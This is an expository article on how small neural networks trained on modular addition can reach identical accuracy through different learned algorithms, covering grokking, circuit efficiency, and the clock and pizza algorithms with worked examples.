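# Different learned algorithms behind identical accuracy in small neural networks

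## The task, the networks and what accuracy leaves open

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the program's outputs match the right answers. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of questions the network answers correctly. Two networks can both score 100% on a task but reach their answers by different steps, much as one pupil multiplies 25 by 16 column by column and another calculates four times 100. Researchers have studied this most closely in small networks that learn arithmetic, because the networks are simple enough to analyze in detail and the task is small enough to test every possible question.

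### Modular addition

The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. A clock face does this with p = 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with p = 59, so the inputs and the answer run from 0 to 58. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113. Both moduli are prime, which rules out a shortcut that works for p = 12, where the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together determine the answer.

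The network receives each number as a token, an arbitrary label rather than a quantity. Nothing in the token for 7 shows that it is next to 8, so the network has to learn any ordering of the numbers during training.

### A one-layer network, step by step

The main networks in both studies are single-layer versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A pair (a, b) passes through four stages.

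1. **Embedding.** A learned table holds a list of 128 numbers, a vector, for each token. The network looks up one vector for a and one for b.
2. **Attention.** Four units called attention heads mix the vectors. Each head computes mixing proportions from the vectors themselves, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors in those proportions. Since the proportions depend on the inputs and also multiply them, attention can form products of information about a and information about b. Zhong and colleagues also built a version with constant attention, in which the proportions never change and the heads simply sum the two embeddings.
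3. **ReLU layer.** Each of 512 hidden units (neurons) takes a weighted sum of what reaches it, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the name of this cut-off.
4. **Logits.** A last set of weights turns the result into one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The highest logit is the network's answer.

Zhong and colleagues also trained simpler networks that have no attention. These networks add the two embeddings and pass the sum through a ReLU layer.

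The networks need a nonlinear step, in the ReLU layer or in attention. If a network only added a contribution from a to a contribution from b, the logit for an answer c would have the form f(a, c) + g(b, c). The sum of the correct answers' logits over all pairs would then include every f term and every g term exactly once. So would the sum of the logits for the answers one above the correct ones. The two totals would be equal, so the correct answer could not have the higher logit on every pair.

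### Training, accuracy and weight decay

Training starts from random weights. Each step runs the training examples through the network and computes a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the correct answer's logit rises relative to the others. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With p = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs. Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of them, about 2,785, for 20,000 steps. Training accuracy is the share of those pairs that the network answers correctly. Held-out accuracy is the same measure on the remaining 696 or so, which were not used in training.

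Both teams added weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. A weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps offsetting the shrinkage. Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, weight decay therefore favors those with smaller weights.

The weights keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%, because widening the gap between the right logit and the wrong ones can always lower the loss further. Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on only 30% of the pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but held-out accuracy rose only after about 10,000 rounds. This delayed rise is known as grokking.

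### Numbers on a circle

After training, the embeddings often have a shape. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the 59 vectors along the directions in which they vary most, the points in many networks lay on a circle. In such a plane the embedding of a number a is close to the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p.

The frequency k is a whole number that counts how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. At k = 1 and p = 12, they are arranged as on an ordinary clock face, 30° apart. At k = 5 the step is 150°, which puts 0, 1, 2 and 3 at twelve, five, ten and three o'clock. Each number still has its own place, and adding the angles of two numbers still gives the angle of their sum. When p is prime, both properties hold for every k from 1 to p − 1. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so p = 59 allows 29 distinct circles.

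A vector of 128 numbers can hold several circles. One constant-attention network relied mainly on three, with k = 17, 3 and 44. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The circle suits the task because angles wrap around, so a turn of 370° ends where a turn of 10° does. Numbers laid out along a line would need an extra step, subtracting p whenever the total reached p or more. But by the strict measure that Zhong and colleagues applied, only about 34% of their fully accurate one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

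### What accuracy leaves open

The task has only 3,481 pairs, so a network that answers all the training and held-out pairs correctly has answered every possible question. With an image classifier or a language model, there is always another input to test. Since all fully accurate networks on this task give the same answer to every pair, accuracy provides no further information about any of them.

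That table constrains the network only loosely. The network produces 59 logits for each pair, 205,379 in all, and perfect accuracy requires only that the correct logit exceed the other 58 for its pair, by any amount. Multiplying each pair's logits by a positive number, even a different one for each pair, would change none of the answers. On any one circle, the logits of the clock and pizza algorithms, the two solutions after which Zhong and colleagues named their paper, differ by such a factor. Accuracy also places no direct condition on any of the network's more than 200,000 weights.

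A network that had only memorized its training answers would have to guess on the held-out pairs and would be right about once in 59 tries. Perfect held-out accuracy therefore shows that the network computes something that works on new pairs, but it does not identify the computation. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly argue that knowing a language model was trained to predict the next word reveals little about how it does so.

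Zhong and colleagues kept only the runs that reached 100% held-out accuracy, so comparing accuracy could not have revealed the differences they report between these networks.

### Function, algorithm and circuit

Two networks can "do the same thing" in several senses, which a scheme from neuroscience helps to separate. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the bill, and a refund cancels a purchase. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for instance with Arabic numerals, from the right, carrying when a column exceeds 9. The level of implementation covers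 the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and a till adds with transistors.

For a network that does modular addition, the function is the table of 3,481 answers. The algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities computed between input and answer. The circuit, which takes the place of Marr's hardware, is the set of neurons, attention heads and weights that carry out the algorithm. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made of features (directions in a layer's activity) and the weights that connect them.

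Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Even when the representation is fixed, several algorithms can often carry out the same process, and the choice among them may depend on efficiency, error tolerance or the hardware. A property of the function also need not hold at the lower levels. For example, the sum a + b does not depend on the order of the inputs, but a network may process its first and second inputs quite differently when computing it.

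*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and circuit, which is easier to draw in a cash register. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had a further level between the two, at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. One can always record every multiplication a network performs on an input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats such a record as a formal proof of the output, but usually a poor explanation, neither concise nor illuminating. If the record counted as the algorithm, almost any two trained networks would also be running different algorithms, since their weights differ.

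A claim that two networks share an algorithm therefore needs to specify the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all the neighbors of a point before moving further out. If one programmer writes it with a linked list and another with a queue, the strategy is the same, but the machine code can differ considerably.

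### Three kinds of hidden difference

Equal accuracy can conceal three kinds of difference, and each calls for different evidence.

Two networks have an *off-training difference* when they agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs. The extreme case is a pure lookup table, like the "Blockhead" that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Beckmann and Queloz describe Blockhead as mimicking intelligence with a huge memorized list of inputs and outputs. Held-out accuracy detects this kind of difference if the held-out examples include inputs on which the networks disagree. In modular addition, this is easy to ensure because we can test every pair.

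Two networks have a *score difference* if they give the same answers on every input but differ in their logits or in how much disturbance those answers survive. Zhong and colleagues compared two fully accurate networks and found that the correct answer's logit depended clearly on the difference a − b in the network with constant attention, but not in the one with ordinary attention. When the correct logit is only slightly higher than the next highest, a small change to the weights or embeddings can change the answer. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, so damaging a network can provide evidence about its algorithm even when its normal answers are perfect.

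Two networks have an *internal difference* if they produce the same logits on every input but differ inside. Some internal differences are trivial. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, gives an equivalent network. With ReLU units, doubling everything that feeds a unit and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found differences well beyond these in two-layer linear networks. Networks with the same function could have dissimilar internal representations, and networks with similar representations could have different functions. Robustness to noise in the weights tied the representation to the task, but good generalization and robustness to input noise did not. Braun and colleagues analyzed the linear networks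 mathematically, but their evidence for nonlinear networks, the kind that modular addition requires, comes from simulations.

None of the three kinds of difference is by itself a difference in algorithm. Two networks that take the same steps will have different scores if one of them doubles all its logits at the end. Two different algorithms could also, in principle, produce identical logits.

### The universality hypothesis

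Even if accuracy does not determine the mechanism, training might still do so in practice. The universality hypothesis is the claim that networks trained on similar data converge on similar internal solutions. In a 2015 study of what they called "convergent learning", Li and colleagues asked whether networks with similar performance learn largely the same features or radically different ones that work equally well. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights, and the accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. They paired units across networks by how closely their activity correlated over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, while others had no counterpart. Groups of units often covered the same low-dimensional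 space of features even though the individual units differed.

These classifiers got about four in ten images wrong, and not necessarily the same ones, so some of their internal differences could correspond to differences in their answers. Networks that perform modular addition with perfect accuracy avoid this problem because they all give the same answers.

Olah and colleagues gave the universality hypothesis its best-known wording in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, recurred in several image classifiers. They also warned that correlated responses are weak evidence that two features are the same, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.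 If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could catalogue features once and reuse the catalogue, like a periodic table, but if it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

The 2015 experiment compared units, and the 2020 claim concerned features and circuits. McCracken and colleagues apply the hypothesis at a higher level, that of the abstract algorithm. They say it had come to seem untenable at the lower levels because researchers kept finding different solutions even within modular addition.

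## Memorizing and generalizing networks with the same training accuracy

A network can reach 100% training accuracy by memorizing its training examples or by computing the rule behind them. Grokking lets researchers study both solutions in a single training run, memorization before the late rise in held-out accuracy and the rule after it.

### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights to complete tables of two-input operations such as modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. Each network trained on a random part of its table.

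Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the 9,312 possible questions as training data. Training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have had good reason to think the network had only memorized the training data.

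The delay depended on the amount of training data. For permutations of five objects, when the networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, cutting the data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose at more nearly the same time. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

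Weight decay improved generalization more than any other setting the researchers tried, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. But they ran the original division experiment without weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin, so weight decay alone cannot explain that result.

### Three phases inside one network

Power and colleagues plotted some of the learned weights but did not work out how their networks computed the answers. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for their modulo-113 transformer. Its final algorithm adds the two inputs as angles on circles, at five frequencies. They then used their knowledge of this algorithm to examine snapshots of the network from earlier in training.

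They defined two measures, both computed from the logits. For each answer, the logits over all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. The finished algorithm uses only waves at its five frequencies, so they could keep or delete those waves separately from the rest.

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) at the five frequencies. It falls as the generalizing circuit becomes able to answer questions by itself.
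- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. It stays low as long as the network can answer those pairs without the generalizing circuit. Memorized answers should be spread over a great many waves, so deleting a few should do them little harm.

The two measures divide the run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
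|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and held-out curves are flat. The rising excluded loss shows that the network depends less and less on memorized answers, even for the training pairs, and the falling restricted loss shows that the generalizing circuit is improving. The sum of squared weights shrinks smoothly in this phase and sharply in the cleanup phase that follows. Nanda and colleagues infer from this that weight decay drives the change. Held-out accuracy jumps during cleanup, as the memorizing parts of the network disappear.

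A generalizing circuit can grow for thousands of epochs without improving held-out accuracy because it and the memorizing circuit contribute to the same logits. Suppose the memorizing circuit gives a wrong answer a score of 10 on some held-out pair. The generalizing circuit can raise the right answer's score from 0 to 9, and the network will still get the pair wrong. The network gets it right once the generalizing circuit grows a little more or the memorizing circuit shrinks a little. If many pairs are close to this point at the same time, accuracy rises steeply even though the circuits are changing gradually.

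Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only after the run, because they needed the final network to know which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this order as typical, with researchers analyzing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints. The measures did not let Nanda and colleagues predict when the jump would come. The excluded loss is also somewhat ambiguous, because if an early network had computed some sums correctly at other frequencies, the measure would have counted this as memorization.

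### Circuit efficiency

It may seem odd that training should replace a solution that already answers every training example correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by what each solution costs under weight decay. The network minimizes a total of two terms,

loss on the answers + (α/2) × (weight norm)²,

where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights and α sets the strength of the decay. The first term pushes the weights up and the second pushes them down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits from the same weight norm. When the generalizing circuit is the more efficient one, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even if none of its training answers change.

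For generalization to be delayed, the generalizing circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient, or it would dominate from the start. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. With a slow, efficient generalizing table, the held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made that table less efficient, the held-out loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, it fell immediately. The simulation shows that these properties are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks have them, because the researchers built them in.

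The more informative tests concern the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit handles new examples correctly without needing extra weight for them. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, with memorizing more efficient below it.

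Using addition modulo 113, Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm that memorizing and generalizing networks each need to reach a given logit. To obtain networks that only memorized, they trained on completely random answers. For networks that only generalized, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the logits' norm came from the trigonometric components of the known algorithm. The memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm when there were more training examples, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. However, the required norm also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than generalizing ones.

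The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. If a network has grokked and its training set then shrinks below the critical size, memorizing again becomes the more efficient solution, so further training should destroy the network's ability to generalize. To test this, they trained networks on all the pairs until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on a small subset. Held-out accuracy stayed high if the subset was large enough and fell to nearly zero if it was not, with a sharp boundary. The boundary was in almost the same place for every strength of weight decay, as they had predicted, because that strength affects neither circuit's efficiency. They found the same pattern on other tasks.

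Ungrokking is strong evidence for the efficiency account. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, but that can't explain this result, because the researchers only removed examples. The result also rules out the simpler idea that long training always leads toward the general rule.

The evidence for *semi-grokking*, in which a network ends up partway between the two solutions, is weaker. Near the critical size, the theory allows either a mixture of the two circuits or one clearly dominant circuit. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, about 12% to 16% of the table. At least six clearly finished with middling held-out accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with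 more training.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization (a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data in arbitrary ways), but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favors the generalizing circuit and that weight decay adds to this preference, but they did not test this.

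*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly that grokking does not require a fall in the weight norm. In the paper, a two-layer network grokked a modular arithmetic task without weight decay, and its weight norm increased during training.

Their own explanation concerns the network's features, the quantities that its hidden neurons compute from the inputs. In what researchers call the *lazy* regime, the weights w stay so close to their random starting values w₀ that the network's output f on an input x is approximately

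f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The sensitivities stay fixed, so training can only combine the random features that the network started with. This may be enough to fit the training set, but it generalizes badly if those features suit the task poorly. In the later *rich* regime, the features themselves change and the network finds a solution that generalizes. On this view, the memorizing solution is whatever the network can do with its initial features.

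Kumar and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the training answers, so the features hardly change. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it could eliminate grokking. The same adjustment worked on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used.

They also studied a simpler task in which the target is the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. With D-dimensional inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features can generalize from around D. Grokking is possible between these amounts because there are too few examples to generalize with the initial features but enough to do so with learned ones. This fits Power and colleagues' observation that the delay disappears when data are plentiful.

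The feature account can also explain some results that seemed to support weight norm as the cause of grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) related grokking to weight norm, induced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on algorithmic ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights matter because they are one way to make a network lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor initialization that can be corrected at the start instead of during training. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

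The two accounts are largely compatible. Varma and colleagues leave open why generalizing circuits develop slowly, and Kumar and colleagues offer a reason. But slow feature learning does not obviously explain ungrokking, since a network that has grokked has already learned its features, whereas efficiency explains why the network loses them. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines parts of both accounts. It describes training that quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly toward the rich one, with weight decay able to trigger or speed up the second stage.

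### Two subnetworks in one network

If two solutions compete during training, it should be possible to find the neurons that implement each one. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for them in a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. Each input was a string of 40 values, all either +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of three of those values. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply.

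At various points in training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, keeping the fewest that still gave all the same predictions. Before the jump in held-out accuracy, they had to keep a large part of the network. Afterwards, they needed only six neurons in three of their five runs and eight in the other two. The incoming weights of these few neurons were of ordinary size until shortly before the jump, then grew quickly while the others decayed. Eight neurons are enough to have one for each combination of three signs, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a version that needs only six. A solution with four neurons also exists, but none of their runs produced it.

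They also showed that "memorization" does not quite describe the early solution. Before their network grokked modular addition, its held-out accuracy was already above chance and matched the share of held-out questions that appeared in the training set with the inputs swapped. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before it learned to add. On division, where swapping the inputs changes the answer, held-out accuracy at this stage was nearly zero.

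A network that sums its two input embeddings, such as the attention-free networks of Zhong and colleagues, must give the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), even before training. If it memorized a random 80% of the pairs, it would also answer about 80% of the held-out pairs correctly, because it would have trained on those pairs in the reverse order. High held-out accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a general rule, unless the researchers hold out both orders of each pair or the accuracy is close to 100%.

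In these experiments, one subnetwork eventually displaced the other. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found a way to keep both subnetworks. They trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs modulo 97 and replaced the answers to 35% of the training pairs with random ones. No rule produces the random answers, so a network has to memorize them. Without weight decay or other regularization, the networks learned nearly all the training answers, including the random ones, and also answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly.

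To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues measured how close each neuron's weights were to a single wave. If the weights have Fourier components u₁, u₂, …, their *inverse participation ratio* is

Σ|uᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|uᵢ|²)².

The ratio is 1 when only one component is nonzero and 1/p when all p components are equally large. The neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. When the researchers removed neurons starting with the lowest ratio, the network stopped producing the random answers it had memorized but kept its high held-out accuracy. When they started with the highest ratio, held-out accuracy fell but the network still produced the random answers. Since each removal order damaged one ability and largely spared the other, the network must have contained two separable circuits.

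Regularization changed the balance between periodic and memorizing neurons. With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic. Held-out accuracy was 100%, but training accuracy settled at about 65%, because the network gave the true sum even where the training data contained a random answer. It had learned those random answers earlier in training, when training accuracy reached 100% before suddenly dropping. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to several neurons being able to share a frequency, so the solution still works when one is lost. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' activity, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output.

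The random answers made the memorizing circuit visible. If all the training answers had been correct, both circuits would have favored the same answers on the training pairs, and a network that kept its memorized answers could have scored as perfectly as one that had discarded them. A network may therefore use both solutions.

### Structure present before the jump

Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not use its final frequencies during the memorization phase, which suggests that it memorizes first and then starts to build the generalizing circuit. Studies from 2026 found that the circuit starts to form earlier.

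He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace the frequencies back to the random starting weights. Each hidden neuron begins with a mixture of frequencies, which then compete. The winner is the frequency that best combines a large initial size with a good match between the phases (peak positions) of its input and output waves. They prove that this frequency grows exponentially faster than the others. In their account of grokking, a disturbed version of the same competition occurs while the network memorizes, followed by two generalization stages in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the frequencies. Their theory mainly covers networks that square each neuron's input instead of using ReLU, and most of their experiments train on the complete table, which leaves no held-out pairs for observing grokking.

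In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found more direct evidence by trying to recover the algorithm from networks that had not grokked. The networks had 256 hidden ReLU neurons and trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. For each neuron, Swaroop measured the main frequency and the phases of its weights, then replaced the weights with perfect waves with the same frequency and phases. When 30% of the training answers were corrupted, the original networks scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, which is below chance, and the rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The method also gave substantial accuracy on snapshots from the moment training accuracy first reached 99%, when the original networks' held-out accuracy was still close to zero. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network has already encoded while memorizing.

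This conclusion depends on what counts as encoding an algorithm. The rebuilt networks are far cleaner than the originals because every neuron receives a perfect wave of the same size. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random input phases, setting each neuron's output phase to the sum of its two input phases. At the same width, these networks scored about 98.5%, so the trained weights need to supply only matching frequencies and this phase relation in enough neurons. That is unlikely to happen by accident, and Swaroop used random weights as a control to check that the extraction alone did not produce the result. But the networks that scored 0.40% were not using this information successfully.

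Swaroop's result may differ from that of Nanda and colleagues because the two methods measure different things. Restricted loss depends on how strongly the key frequencies affect the logits. Swaroop's method discards the strength of each wave, so it can detect a pattern too weak to affect the answers. The architectures also differ, and nobody has shown that the transformer of Nanda and colleagues contained the same early pattern. If it did, the circuit-formation phase would mostly amplify a structure that was already there. The circuit also changes in size during the delay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found that the computation in a network with two hidden layers became concentrated in fewer neurons before held-out accuracy rose.

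### When the solution changes

Held-out questions distinguish a network that has memorized its training pairs from one that can add, provided that they aren't just training pairs with the numbers swapped. They are much less useful for telling when one solution replaced the other. Judging by the held-out curve, the network studied by Nanda and colleagues changed at around epoch 10,000, but its generalizing circuit had been growing since about epoch 1,400. Snapshots from epochs 1,400 and 9,000 would have nearly the same training accuracy and nearly the same low held-out accuracy, even though the circuit that computes the sum is almost unused in the first and almost complete in the second.

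## How the clock and pizza algorithms compute a modular sum

Networks that have learned to add, rather than memorize, can add in different ways. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that place the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two inputs and reads the answer from the midpoint's direction, which requires only taking absolute values.

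### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first described this algorithm under the name "Fourier multiplication". It has three steps on a circle with frequency k, where w = 2πk/p.

1. The network embeds a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It finds the point whose angle is the sum of these two angles. The embeddings contain coordinates rather than angles, so the network uses two trigonometric identities:
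   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the coordinates of this point by those of the point for c and adds the two products:
   cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The result is the logit for c. If c is correct, w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns and the logit is 1. Every other answer gets a lower logit.

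Step 3 needs only fixed weights, because the coordinates of c do not depend on the inputs. Step 2 is harder because it needs products of the two inputs' coordinates, which attention can supply. If a head copies cos wa to its output and attends more to the first input when cos wb is high, its output contains the product cos wa cos wb.

Nanda and colleagues found these products in their modulo-113 network. Two of its four heads approximately computed second-degree polynomials in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, while the other two made the embeddings larger. In the ReLU layer, 433 of the 512 neurons also approximated such a polynomial. Along one direction in the neurons' activity, the researchers measured 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb at k = 14, which is nearly a multiple of cos w(a + b). They found ten such directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.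 Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same logit. These results show that the network computes and uses the products, but not how attention and the ReLU layer divide that computation.

With p = 59, a single circle barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answer, which scores cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. Networks therefore add the logits from several circles, since a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44 weighted equally, the correct answer scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.94.

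### The pizza algorithm

The pizza algorithm starts from the same embeddings but averages them instead of multiplying them. The midpoint is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The right-hand side shows that the midpoint's distance from the center depends only on a − b, and the line on which it lies depends only on a + b. That line is at half the angle of the sum. Adding a whole turn to the sum's angle leaves the sum unchanged but adds half a turn to the half-angle, so the sum fixes the half-angle only up to half a turn. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the center, on both sides of the center.

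There are p such lines, one for each answer. The points closer to one line than to any other form two thin slices on opposite sides of the circle, like pizza slices. With p = 59, there are 118 slices, each about 3° wide.

To get the answer from the midpoint, the network has to double its angle, which turns opposite directions into the same direction. Zhong and colleagues give the doubled point as

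|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).

From here the network continues as in step 3 of the clock algorithm. The pizza logit for an answer c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c),

which is the clock logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center.

The doubling relies on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Both sides are 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, the network can compute the two coordinates of the doubled point as

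|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b)
(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin w(a + b).

The second line is the first with the axes rotated by 45°. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the four absolute values need only eight hidden neurons per circle.

The extra factor in the pizza logit can arise without this particular approximation. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of two angles that treats both angles alike has the cosine of half their difference as a factor. A ReLU neuron with no added constant preserves the size of this factor, because doubling its input doubles its output. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the factor in its logits, not by the exact circuit that produces them. They also mention a simpler way to score an answer, by taking the absolute value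 of the midpoint's coordinate along that answer's line. This method gives a different logit pattern, and they did not commonly find it in trained networks.

### An example on a clock face

On an ordinary clock face (p = 12 and k = 1, with 0 at twelve o'clock), the pairs (1, 3) and (10, 6) both sum to 4. The clock algorithm maps both pairs to the four o'clock position. Answer 4 gets a logit of 1, and answers 3 and 5 get 0.87.

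In the pizza algorithm, the two pairs give different points. The midpoint between one o'clock and three o'clock lies toward two o'clock, at 0.87 of the distance from the center to the edge. The midpoint between ten o'clock and six o'clock lies toward eight o'clock, at 0.5 of that distance. Two o'clock and eight o'clock are at opposite ends of the same line, and doubling either number gives 4 on the clock. Answer 4 gets a logit of 0.87 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Answers 3 and 5 get 0.75 for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. Answer 4 has the highest logit for both pairs, but by a smaller margin for (10, 6).

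The approximation with absolute values also gives the right answer for the pair (1, 3). The midpoint has coordinates (0.43, 0.75), measured toward twelve o'clock and three o'clock. The approximate doubled point is (−0.32, 0.61), compared with an exact value of (−0.43, 0.75). Answer 4 still has the highest logit, at 0.69, followed by answer 3 at 0.61 and answer 5 at 0.58.

### Opposite numbers

The pizza algorithm fails on numbers directly opposite each other, which Zhong and colleagues call antipodal pairs. The midpoint of 1 and 7 on the clock face is the center, which has no direction, so all twelve pizza logits are zero. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, although the answers for the three pairs are 8, 10 and 0. The clock algorithm works on these pairs because its logits don't depend on the distance between the inputs.

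If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the smallest value of the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is about 0.027. For those inputs, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up on a single circle falls from 0.006 to 0.00015, so slight noise could reverse their order.

Using several circles helps here too. Numbers that differ by 2 are 177° apart on the circle with k = 44 but only 37° apart on the one with k = 3, so the second circle can determine the answer when the first can't.

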